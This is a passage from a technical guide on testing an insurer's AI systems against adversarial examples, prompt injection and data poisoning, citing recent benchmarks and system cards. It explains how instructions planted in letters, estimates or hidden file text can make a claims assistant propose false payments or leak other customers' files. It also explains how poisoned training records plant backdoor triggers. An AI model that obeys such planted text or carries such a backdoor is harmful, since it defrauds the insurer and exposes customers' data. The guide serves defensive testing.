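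Google first considered keeping a retrained copy of the model secret. Adversarial examples made with one substitute model fooled such a copy 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, and attackers who trained several substitutes did better. Google then deployed a stronger defence. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues concede that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect limit, because an attacker could change 1,000 bytes and still have working malware. They use it mainly to compare defences.

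#### Traffic signs and four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed attacks on four car models then on sale. The attacks came from three earlier papers and were meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, two succeeded in all three runs and 28 failed in all three. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between models.

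One likely reason is that three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding it each time. The attack hides the sign all ten times with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The same memory helps an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear. If each of ten attempts has a 10% chance of success, at least one works 65% of the time. The first attack would have a much higher average score per video frame, although the second is more likely to affect the car.

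### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

A gradient attack can fail even though adversarial examples are easy to find by other means. Some defences round the input, add randomness or flatten the model's response, so that the gradient vanishes or points the wrong way. *REGroup* (2020) calls this gradient masking and warns that it gives a false sense of security. Several results should make a tester suspicious:

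- A black-box or transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack with the same limit.
- Accuracy stays high even when the tester permits enormous changes.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient search found none.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds steps or restarts, which means that the search stopped too early.

Talluri's toolkit automates some of these checks and detected 92% of known cases in 12 configurations. One of its warning signals is large gradients, so it could miss a defence that makes gradients vanish.

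A faulty attack program can also make a model look robust. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack software, found that one well-known attack succeeded against the same model 99.8% of the time with one library's version and 63.4% of the time with another's.

These checks can expose a bad test, but a good one also needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence rounds pixel values, the tester can calculate gradients through a smooth approximation of the rounding. If it adds randomness, the tester can average over many random draws; Talluri suggests at least 50.

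RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the attack used. It scores each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. One defence's accuracy fell from 71.3% under AutoAttack to 64.2% when testers added adversarial examples from the model on which it was built. Another's fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when testers restarted the attack many more times.

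### A security curve for the photo classifier

A single robustness figure applies to one attacker budget, whereas a security curve shows accuracy over a range of budgets. The table below uses invented figures to compare the insurer's current classifier with one that has undergone adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data. Each figure is the classifier's accuracy under the most effective attack in the test.

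| Largest change per pixel value | Present classifier, transfer attack | Present classifier, white-box attack | Adversarially trained, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% | 84% |
| 1 | 89% | 35% | 80% |
| 2 | 85% | 6% | 75% |
| 4 | 74% | 0% | 62% |
| 8 | 55% | 0% | 35% |
| 64 | 12% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is mainly a check that the test itself works. A change of 64 levels can hide the damage, so a white-box attack that still failed with a change that large would probably be faulty.

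The trained classifier looks much better under attack, but it gets seven more photos in every hundred wrong when nobody is attacking. If a share a of all photos come from white-box attackers with a limit of 4 levels, the present classifier is right on 91% × (1 − a) of photos and the trained one on 84% × (1 − a) + 62% × a. These are equal when a is about 10%. If attackers can only transfer examples, the present classifier still gets 74% of the attacked photos right. Even if the trained one were completely immune to transfer, it would be more accurate overall only if more than 41% of photos were attacks.

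This comparison counts all errors equally. A successful fraud may cost the insurer far more than an honest mistake, so the insurer should repeat the calculation in euros. It could also draw a second curve with the number of queries as the budget.

### Where the benchmarks stand

In April 2026, the best model on RobustBench's main list labelled 93.7% of unaltered images correctly and 73.7% under attack. That entry dates from 2024. An ordinary model scored 94.8% without an attack and 0% with one. The list uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and lets an attack change each colour value in a pixel by at most 8 levels. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best known result on RobustBench is 42.7% under attack.

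Results on ImageNet, which has larger photos in 1,000 categories, are closer to the insurer's case. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 30 defended ImageNet models. Their accuracy averaged 73.1% on unaltered photos and 46.7% under AutoAttack with a limit of 4 levels. On unaltered photos, they were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. Papers on defences rarely report this loss. The choice of attack still affects the scores. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet model scored 48.4% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack.

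Talluri's April 2026 review lists eight assumptions that research on robustness relies on without testing. The two it ranks as most serious are that a model is safe if it withstands a fixed set of attacks, and that average robustness is close to worst-case robustness. Others are that one random draw is enough to test a randomised defence, and that the models on a leaderboard match their published code.

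Talluri tested the second assumption on ten CIFAR-10 models that their developers had defended against ℓ∞ changes. When the attacks also used ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, average accuracy was 12.3 points lower than under ℓ∞ alone, and accuracy under the worst type was 23.5 points lower. The gap between average and worst case was about 11 points, not the 23.5 given in the review's abstract. The review has one author and covers nine sources, so its ranking of the assumptions is mostly judgement. The experiment supports the simpler point that a model defended against one kind of change may be weak against another.

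### Randomised smoothing

All of these results depend on the attacks that testers tried. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain size, including changes from attacks that nobody has invented yet. Talluri credits the method to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019). Unlike exact formal verification, it works on networks of any size:

1. Make many copies of the photo and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value.
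2. Use a small first batch to find the most common label.
3. Use a larger second batch to calculate p, a lower bound on how often the classifier gives that label to noisy copies.
4. If p is above 50%, no change with an ℓ2 size below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the most common label.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all 1,000 copies in the second batch get the label "minor damage". Then, with 99.9% confidence, p is at least 99.3%, and the guaranteed size is 0.25 × 2.46 = 0.62. If the batch had only 100 copies and they all got that label, the guaranteed size would be 0.38.

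An attack of size 0.62 can change one pixel value by 157 brightness levels. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values in a photo, each value can change by only 0.4 of a level, so changing every value by one full level exceeds the guarantee.

The method would also require the insurer to run its classifier more than 1,000 times per photo. The classifier would have to recognise damage through heavy noise, which usually lowers its ordinary accuracy. The guarantee is only that the label is stable, so a wrong label can be guaranteed too. Testers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of photos whose label is both correct and guaranteed against changes up to a stated size. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier and does not protect against a fraudster who sends a photo of someone else's car.

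### Do small changes predict real attacks?

Sceptics argue that criminals do not work this way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade such a system. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real cases and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would do the same for gain. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), real attackers must defeat a whole pipeline, usually without seeing inside it, but their changes can be perceptible. The 28 failures on commercial cars support this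 view.

The same experiments also support the other side. Two of the printed attacks worked every time on one car, although the original papers had reported transfer rates below 50% for both methods. In Gmail, a gradient search was easier than disguising the malware itself, because it only had to fool the model that sorted the files. The lack of recorded attacks is also weak evidence in a case like the insurer's, since a successful evasion would look like an ordinary paid claim.

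Small-change tests are useful for comparing two classifiers under identical conditions, and they can reveal a component that fails when its input changes slightly. They don't predict well how much fraud will succeed. To estimate that, the insurer should ask fraud investigators to try what a claimant with a phone could do, such as choosing a misleading angle, reusing an old photo or painting in a dent with editing software. These attempts cost little and should come first. If they produce excess payments, a gradient attack would add little to what the insurer needs to know before fixing the system.

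## Prompt-injection tests

A prompt-injection test measures how often planted instructions make the insurer's language-model assistant do something that neither the insurer nor the user wanted. The assistant reads letters, searches the archive, proposes payments and answers claimants, so an altered letter can have wider effects than an altered photo, which can mislead the insurer's classifier about one car.

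### Why the attack works

A language model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of tokens. The claims assistant's stream contains the system prompt, the user's request, the repair estimate, the letters and the replies from tools. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the system prompt priority over a letter, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If a sentence in a letter looks enough like a command, the model may carry it out.

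*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from outside data. Database software had the same weakness, and programmers largely solved it by sending commands and user data separately. This does not work for letters, because the assistant has to act on what they contain, such as a claimant's legitimate request to "please pay the garage directly". In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) considers prevention impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

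In direct injection, the attacker reads each reply and can adjust the next message, while the user in an indirect injection may be a claims handler who never notices the planted instructions. Models resist direct attacks slightly better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of direct and 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's automated tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern for the previous generation. The insurer should still test both. A direct test might check whether a claimant can get the assistant to promise a payment that the policy excludes. Attempts to extract the system prompt belong with the model-extraction checks.

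### Building a test for the claims assistant

The tester begins by listing every place where outside text enters the system and who can write it.

| Where text enters | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Chat window | The claimant |
| Free-text fields on the claim form | The claimant |
| Repair estimate | The repair shop, or a claimant who edits the file |
| Letters and attachments | Claimants, witnesses, lawyers, other insurers |
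| Archive of past cases | Anyone whose text became part of an earlier claim |
| Replies from the repair-price feed | The supplier, or someone who has broken into its system |
| File names, document properties and hidden text | Whoever made the file |

The last row is easy to forget because a person who opens the document may see nothing unusual, while the assistant's software extracts everything in it.

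Next, the tester chooses a harmless marker action to stand for each kind of harm. For fraud, the marker could be a proposal of exactly €1,234.56 on an invented claim worth €600. For a data leak, the tester could put a made-up code word in another invented customer's file and check whether it appears in a message about this claim. The tester does all of this in the isolated staging copy.

Two control tests are necessary before the attack. In the first, there is no planted instruction, and the assistant should never perform the marker action. In the second, an authorised user openly asks for the action, and the assistant should be able to perform it. If it can't, every attack will fail, which could be mistaken for resistance. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, includes the second control.

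The marker should also look harmful to the model. A model that would refuse to send a customer's file to a stranger may still add a meaningless word to a summary, so testing with such a word would be a poor way to measure the risk of a leak.

The tester then plants instructions inside realistic letters and estimates, varying their position, language and wording. It helps to develop the attacks on some claims and test them on others. The tester also needs to confirm from the logs that the assistant read the planted text, since an instruction on page 40 tests nothing if the system cut the file off at page 30.

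#### Scoring the runs

Each run needs one score for whether the attack succeeded and another for whether the system completed the user's task. Testers also need separate runs with ordinary letters to measure how often the system blocks legitimate text. These letters should contain requests, such as "please phone before Friday" or "this price is valid only if you approve it by 1 June", because a defence is most likely to misclassify these as attacks.

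Suppose the insurer prepares 40 attack scenarios, runs each ten times, and repeats the test after adding a detector that stops suspicious claims. It also sends 400 legitimate letters through the system with and without the detector.

| Result | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Marker action happened, of 400 attempts | 24 (6%) | 6 (1.5%) |
| Scenarios with at least one success, of 40 | 10 | 5 |
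| Right payment proposed despite the attack, of 400 attempts | 352 (88%) | 300 (75%) |
| Legitimate letters wrongly blocked, of 400 | 0 | 20 (5%) |

The detector prevents three-quarters of the successful attacks, but it also stops more claims before the assistant can finish them. If 3,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims include letters of this kind, the detector would wrongly block about 150 a month. Without the last two rows, a detector that blocked every letter would get a perfect score.

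A program can score the first three rows by checking the payment records and outgoing messages, which avoids the errors of a language-model judge. AgentDojo does this too. *StepGuard* (2026), which develops a model for guarding tool use, reports both attack success and completed tasks. It also uses the AgentDyn benchmark, in which some third-party instructions are helpful and the agent should follow them.

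### Success per attempt, per scenario and within k attempts

The success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that work, and the success rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. The second depends on how many attempts the tester makes, so the number must be stated alongside it. Success within k attempts makes that number explicit. If an attack on scenario i works with probability pᵢ, and repeated attempts on it are independent, then

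success within k attempts = average over all scenarios of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

Suppose the success rate per attempt is 1%. If every scenario has the same 1% chance, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one scenario has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If instead the system always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never fails in the others, the chance is still 1%, because repeating an attack never changes its result. A test that tries each scenario once cannot distinguish the two cases. In the second case, the insurer could find and fix the one bad scenario, which might be a single document type, whereas a 1% weakness everywhere has no single place to fix.

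Repeated attempts make attacks on real systems more likely to succeed, but by less than if every attempt had the same chance. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* reports that strong attacks on that model worked 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. At a constant 4.7% chance per attempt, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

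VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface show the same pattern. Without safeguards, single attempts worked 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If this test also had 14, all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios even without safeguards.

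The insurer can estimate the probability that an attack succeeds within k attempts by applying the pass@k formula given for robustness tests to repeated runs, counting a successful attack as a "success". Ten runs per scenario are enough for k = 10 but not for k = 100, unless the insurer assumes that the attempts are independent.

The threat model determines which k matters. A claimant who files three claims a year with four documents each has 12 attempts, and if each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 11%. A fraud ring with 50 such accounts has 600 attempts and would almost certainly succeed at least once. Someone who sends one malicious email to a thousand companies cares more about the rate per attempt. At 1%, about ten of the thousand assistants would follow the email's instructions, whether the weakness is spread evenly or concentrated in a few of them.

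### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

*AgentDojo* (2024) gave researchers a common way to run such tests. It contained 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated office, banking, travel and team-chat software. A test case pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outsider. The paper acknowledged that the attacks it tested were relatively simple.

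In January 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that used AgentDojo to test agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the office tasks, and tested them on the rest. The best one worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the banking, travel and team-chat settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

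CAISI also compared five tasks an attacker might want the agent to do, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between tasks. Attacks that had the agent download and run a malicious program often worked and would do serious damage. File theft worked less often but would still be too serious to ignore. After 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose to 80%. If every case had the same 57% chance of success on each attempt, two attempts would have raised the average to 82%, so here too the failures were concentrated in some cases.

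The average is also a poor guide for the insurer, because it counts an attack that makes the assistant add a polite sentence to a letter the same as one that reveals another customer's medical details. The report should give a separate rate for each kind of harm.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied adaptive attacks to twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human red-teamers. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mainly used fixed attacks that took no account of the defence. A low success rate for old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a new defence works.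 The attackers in this study had far more skill and time than most fraudsters, so the 90% figure does not predict how often ordinary fraud would succeed.

### Public contests

Contests draw on more varied ideas than one test team is likely to have. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants used direct and indirect attacks to try to make agents built on 22 models misbehave. The agents had simulated tools, and participants did not know which model they were attacking.

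The security company Gray Swan later ran a contest on indirect injection alone. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants against 13 models. Every model failed at least once, which is unsurprising given an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. Some models failed far more often than others, and more capable models were not always more resistant.

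Attacks that worked on more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester who develops attacks on a cheap, weak model and then tries them on a strong one may therefore overestimate the strong model's resistance. CAISI also found families of attacks that worked across many models and scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, turned the contest's results into a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 harmful behaviours, with at most nine attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. They published the test software but kept most of the attack texts private, and offer to run the full benchmark on request. The benchmark contains only attacks that have already worked on some model, so its scores are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often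 attacks succeed in everyday use.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times since. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a new three-week contest with large prizes targets production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. Its results should be more relevant to a company like the insurer than tests of a model alone.

### Results from recent system cards

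The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. On Gray Swan's updated benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among other companies' models, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special safeguards against injection. It tested the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards.

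Scores from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. In July, Schneier quoted an attack success rate within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for Opus 5, in results that covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic also leaves out models that recent contests targeted, because attacks tailored to those models would make them look worse than the rest.

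In other tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with and without its injection safeguards. A program called Shade carried out the coding and computer-use attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser tests used attacks that had already succeeded against an older Claude model, with ten attempts per scenario.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Safeguards off: attempts | Safeguards off: scenarios | Safeguards on: attempts | Safeguards on: scenarios |
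|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The safeguards stopped more than three-quarters of the stronger coding attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test very permissive towards the attacker, because Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the exact target, and repeated attempts may get them detected.

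The ranking of models also depended on the attacker. The earlier coding attacker had a 2.68% success rate against Opus 5 with safeguards off, lower than its rate against Fable 5.1. The stronger attacker had a 90.93% success rate against Opus 5, much higher than its rate against Fable 5.1. In the computer-use test, the two measures ranked the models differently. Five attacks succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, while two succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario.

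#### The model that actually answers

Fable 5.1 has a classifier that blocks risky cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among those requests, not the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests. In the browser test without safeguards, 8 of the 29 successful attacks happened without a fallback to Opus 4.8.

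A company that rents such a model should therefore log which model gave each answer, include fallbacks in the deployed configuration, and retest after an update. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, which came out in November, still uses older models as fallbacks but blocks about 55% fewer requests. The share of requests that reaches each model has changed, so the results for 5.1 may not apply to 5.2.

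Testers can misread the configuration. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used Claude's reasoning mode because the default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected the figures in the September card.

### What a test of each defence must check

| Defence | How it works | What the test must check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained resistance | Training teaches the model not to obey commands in outside text | New attacks that played no part in training; legitimate requests that the model should still follow; every model that may answer |
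| Detector | A separate classifier inspects incoming text or outgoing tool calls | Attacks tuned against the detector and model together; legitimate text that it blocks; what the system does after a block |
| Limits by design | Ordinary software restricts what outside text can trigger | Every route from outside text to an action; harm still possible within the limits; tasks that the system can no longer do |

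OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them against indirect injection. In these tests, the share of attacks withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, which made successful attacks about 18 times rarer. But a model trained against one attacker may learn defenses specific to that attacker, so the result needs to be confirmed with others. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had produced no training data, and an injection test needs the same separation. The company has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score too well on them for the results to be useful.

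Marking outside text so that the model can recognise it also depends on the model handling the marked text as intended. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions that Microsoft uses one such technique, called spotlighting. Testers should treat marking like trained resistance and try attacks that imitate or refer to the markings.

Detectors can work at two points. Anthropic's probes check a tool's results before the model acts on them, while another classifier blocks dangerous tool calls before they run. The browser test used both. Anthropic reasons that an attack would have to defeat each one independently. But both may miss the same attacks, as in evasion testing, so a tester should attack the complete system.

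#### Designs that limit what text can trigger

The insurer could split the assistant into two models. The first would read the letters and estimates but have no tools, and could return only a few fixed fields, such as the repair cost and the invoice date. The second would propose the payment from those fields without seeing the documents. A planted command could not reach the second model as long as the software accepts only a number where it expects a number. The insurer can check this with an ordinary software test that makes the first model return a sentence in the cost field and confirms that the software rejects it.

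The attack could still change the figure that the reading model reports. If that model reports €1,900 for an estimate of €900, the payment model will use the false figure even if it works correctly. The test should therefore include injected instructions to misreport each field. A false fact planted in the archive without an instruction belongs in the data-poisoning checks.

Other designs, such as Microsoft's FIDES, label each piece of data with its source and forbid certain actions if they depend on outside text. The tester has to look for places where the label gets lost, for example when the assistant summarises a letter, saves the summary in the archive and later reads it back as if it were the insurer's own text.

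Strict limits also remove useful functions. The divided assistant could not follow a claimant's reasonable request to pay the garage directly unless the insurer added a field for it. A fair comparison between this assistant and a detector would test both on the same legitimate letters.

### One model with different permissions

Suppose the insurer wants to give the assistant an email tool. Before release, the insurer runs 400 attacks in the staging copy. Half are meant to raise a payment, and half to send another invented customer's file to an outside address. The model tries to obey in 20 attacks of each kind, or 10% overall. The insurer then replays those same attacks under stricter permissions.

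| Permissions, each added to those above | False payments | Files sent out | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payments up to €2,000; email to any address | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| Email only to the claimant's registered address | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| A handler confirms each payment and rejects 15 of the 20 false ones | 5 | 0 | 1.25% |
| Software rejects payments well above the repair-price feed's estimate, including 4 of the last 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25% |

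The test record should include both how often the model attempts to follow the injected instructions and how often harm results. The attempt rate is 10% in every row, so it does not show the effect of the permissions. Recording only the 0.25% rate of completed harm would hide how much the insurer now depends on its handlers and price feed.

The email restriction works only against an outsider. If the claimant is the attacker, the assistant could still email all 20 files to the claimant's registered address. The insurer should therefore repeat the test with that address as the target. A better fix than the restriction would be to remove other customers' names and details from the archive before the assistant can search it.

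Confirmation steps need a test with real handlers. In a trial where one payment in ten is false, handlers know to look for trouble, but in daily work they might see one in several thousand. The insurer can mix a few false test payments into a normal day's work and count how many the handlers reject. It should also measure how long confirmation takes, since 6,000 payments a month at two minutes each would take 200 hours of staff time. The confirmation screen should show the original estimate next to the proposed payment. If it shows only the assistant's summary, which the planted text may also have altered, the handler would have nothing reliable to check the payment against.

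## Data-poisoning checks

An altered photo or letter mainly affects the claim it arrives with, but poisoned data stays in the system and can affect any later claim. Because it stays there, the insurer also has a chance to find it before it does harm.

### Where poison can enter

| Entry point | Who could tamper with it | What the insurer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data | For the classifier, the people who label photos; for the rented language model, anyone who publishes text on the web | All of the classifier's data, none of the language model's |
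| Fine-tuning data | Staff or contractors who prepare examples for later training | Every example |
| User feedback | Claimants who rate answers, if the insurer trains on the ratings | Ratings and the accounts behind them |
| Retrieval store | Anyone whose text becomes part of the archive of past cases | Every document |
| Long-term memory | Claimants, if the assistant saves notes between conversations | Every note |
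| Pre-trained components | The publisher of the public image network, or someone who swaps the file | The parameters, but rarely the training data |

Even text on the open web is a practical way to poison a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a language model's training set. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents there would need to plant comments on about 190,000 pages, which a program could do. The insurer can't check the rented model for this, so it can only ask what checks the supplier makes and limit what the assistant may do.

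### Lost accuracy and hidden backdoors

Some poisoning makes a system worse at everything. If a labeller swaps the labels on a tenth of the training photos at random, the classifier will probably make more mistakes on all kinds of photos, and an ordinary accuracy test should detect this.

An accuracy test can miss a backdoor. Suppose the labeller marks 200 photos of scratched cars as total losses, and each of these cars has the same sticker on its bumper. The classifier may learn that the sticker means a total loss. If none of the 1,000 photos in the accuracy test shows the sticker, the classifier still scores 94%.

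Experiments confirm that the attack success rate can rise while accuracy barely changes. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), a few dozen poisoned recordings sharply raised the attack success rate, while accuracy stayed near 94.7%. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) planted backdoors in language-model agents. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and the agents' scores on a standard benchmark fell by less than 1%.

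In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models and compared them with clean models trained in the same way. Average accuracy on four benchmarks differed by no more than about 2.5%. The score on one of the four, which tests truthfulness, differed by up to 10%, so a strange result on a single benchmark can hint at tampering. A user would need a matching clean model to notice the difference, and the insurer doesn't have one.

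### Tracing and comparing data versions

The insurer should store the source, date, labeller and hash of every training record, as it does for the parts of the deployed configuration. A program can then list what each new version of the data adds, removes or relabels, and who made the changes.

Comparing contributors works much better than checking records at random. Suppose ten people each label 5,000 photos of cars, and one of them falsely labels 250 cars as total losses. A random check of 300 of the 50,000 photos has a 78% chance of including at least one of these false labels, but one wrong label would attract little attention because honest labellers also make mistakes. If 3% of the cars are total losses, however, an honest labeller reports about 150 and the dishonest one reports about 400. More than 60% of those 400 labels are wrong, so a second assessor who checks just ten of them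 will almost certainly see the problem.

This check fails if the poisoned records have the right labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls an attack clean-label if a person who inspects a poisoned record would agree with its label. A labeller could, for example, add the sticker to photos of genuine total losses. The insurer would then have to look for unusual features that many photos from one source share.

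Checks on feedback need to compare accounts. Suppose the insurer trains its assistant on 20,000 ratings, and a fraud ring submits 20 from each of its 50 accounts. The ring then supplies 5% of the data, which a limit of one rating per account would cut to about 0.25%. In an earlier experiment on human feedback, a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. Other attacks may need fewer poisoned ratings, so 5% is not a safe limit.

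For a pre-trained component, the insurer can compare the file's hash with the one its publisher lists. A match means that nobody changed the file after publication, but it could still have been poisoned before then, by the publisher or through the publisher's data.

### Planting marked records

The insurer can measure its defences by poisoning a copy of its own training pipeline:

1. Choose a harmless marker, such as a blue square on the bumper, that appears in no real photo.
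2. Add the marker to some photos of minor damage and label them as total losses.
3. Send them through the usual checks and filters, and count how many remain.
4. Train a test classifier on what is left, and measure its accuracy on ordinary photos.
5. Add the marker to new photos of minor damage, and count how many the classifier labels as total losses.
6. Repeat with different numbers of marked photos, and several times for each number, because training runs vary.

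The exercise also needs a run with no marked records, since the blue square might confuse even a clean classifier. The test classifier must never go live. An invented set of results, for 50,000 training photos, might look like this:

| Marked photos added | Left after filters | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Marked test photos labelled total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| 50 | 20 | 94% | 3% |
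| 250 | 100 | 94% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 94% | 97% |

The filters catch 60% of the marked photos no matter how many are added, but the backdoor's success depends on how many remain. A labeller who handles 5,000 photos could easily add the 250 needed for the backdoor to work about half the time.

#### How well filters work

Published catch rates vary widely. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of images and text, caught an average of 98.4% of poisoned records in 19 test sets, while three rival filters averaged between 7% and 47%. TraceGuard also removed 5.4% of clean records. If it had the same rates on the insurer's 50,000 photos, 250 of them poisoned, it would miss about four poisoned photos and discard about 2,700 good ones, or 11 for each poisoned photo. Some of the discarded good photos may show the rare kinds of damage that are most important for training the classifier.

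Filters designed for other purposes are worse at catching poisoned data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested a classifier that selects well-written web text for training. It accepted 42.6% of the text from one collection of poisoned text but only 11.2% of ordinary English pages. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), three programs that look for unusual text found no poisoned examples in most setups, because the examples read like normal training data. An Anthropic stress test in October 2026 also found that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

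Even an excellent filter may not be enough if the attacker can add many records. In the speech experiment, filtering out 99% of the poisoned recordings still left 54, about as many as the attack needed.

#### The number of poisoned records

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment on this question up to that time. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

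The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference in fine-tuning.

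The insurer should therefore record its results as a count as well as a percentage. A limit of 0.1% would allow 50 poisoned photos in a set of 50,000 and 1,000 in a set of a million.

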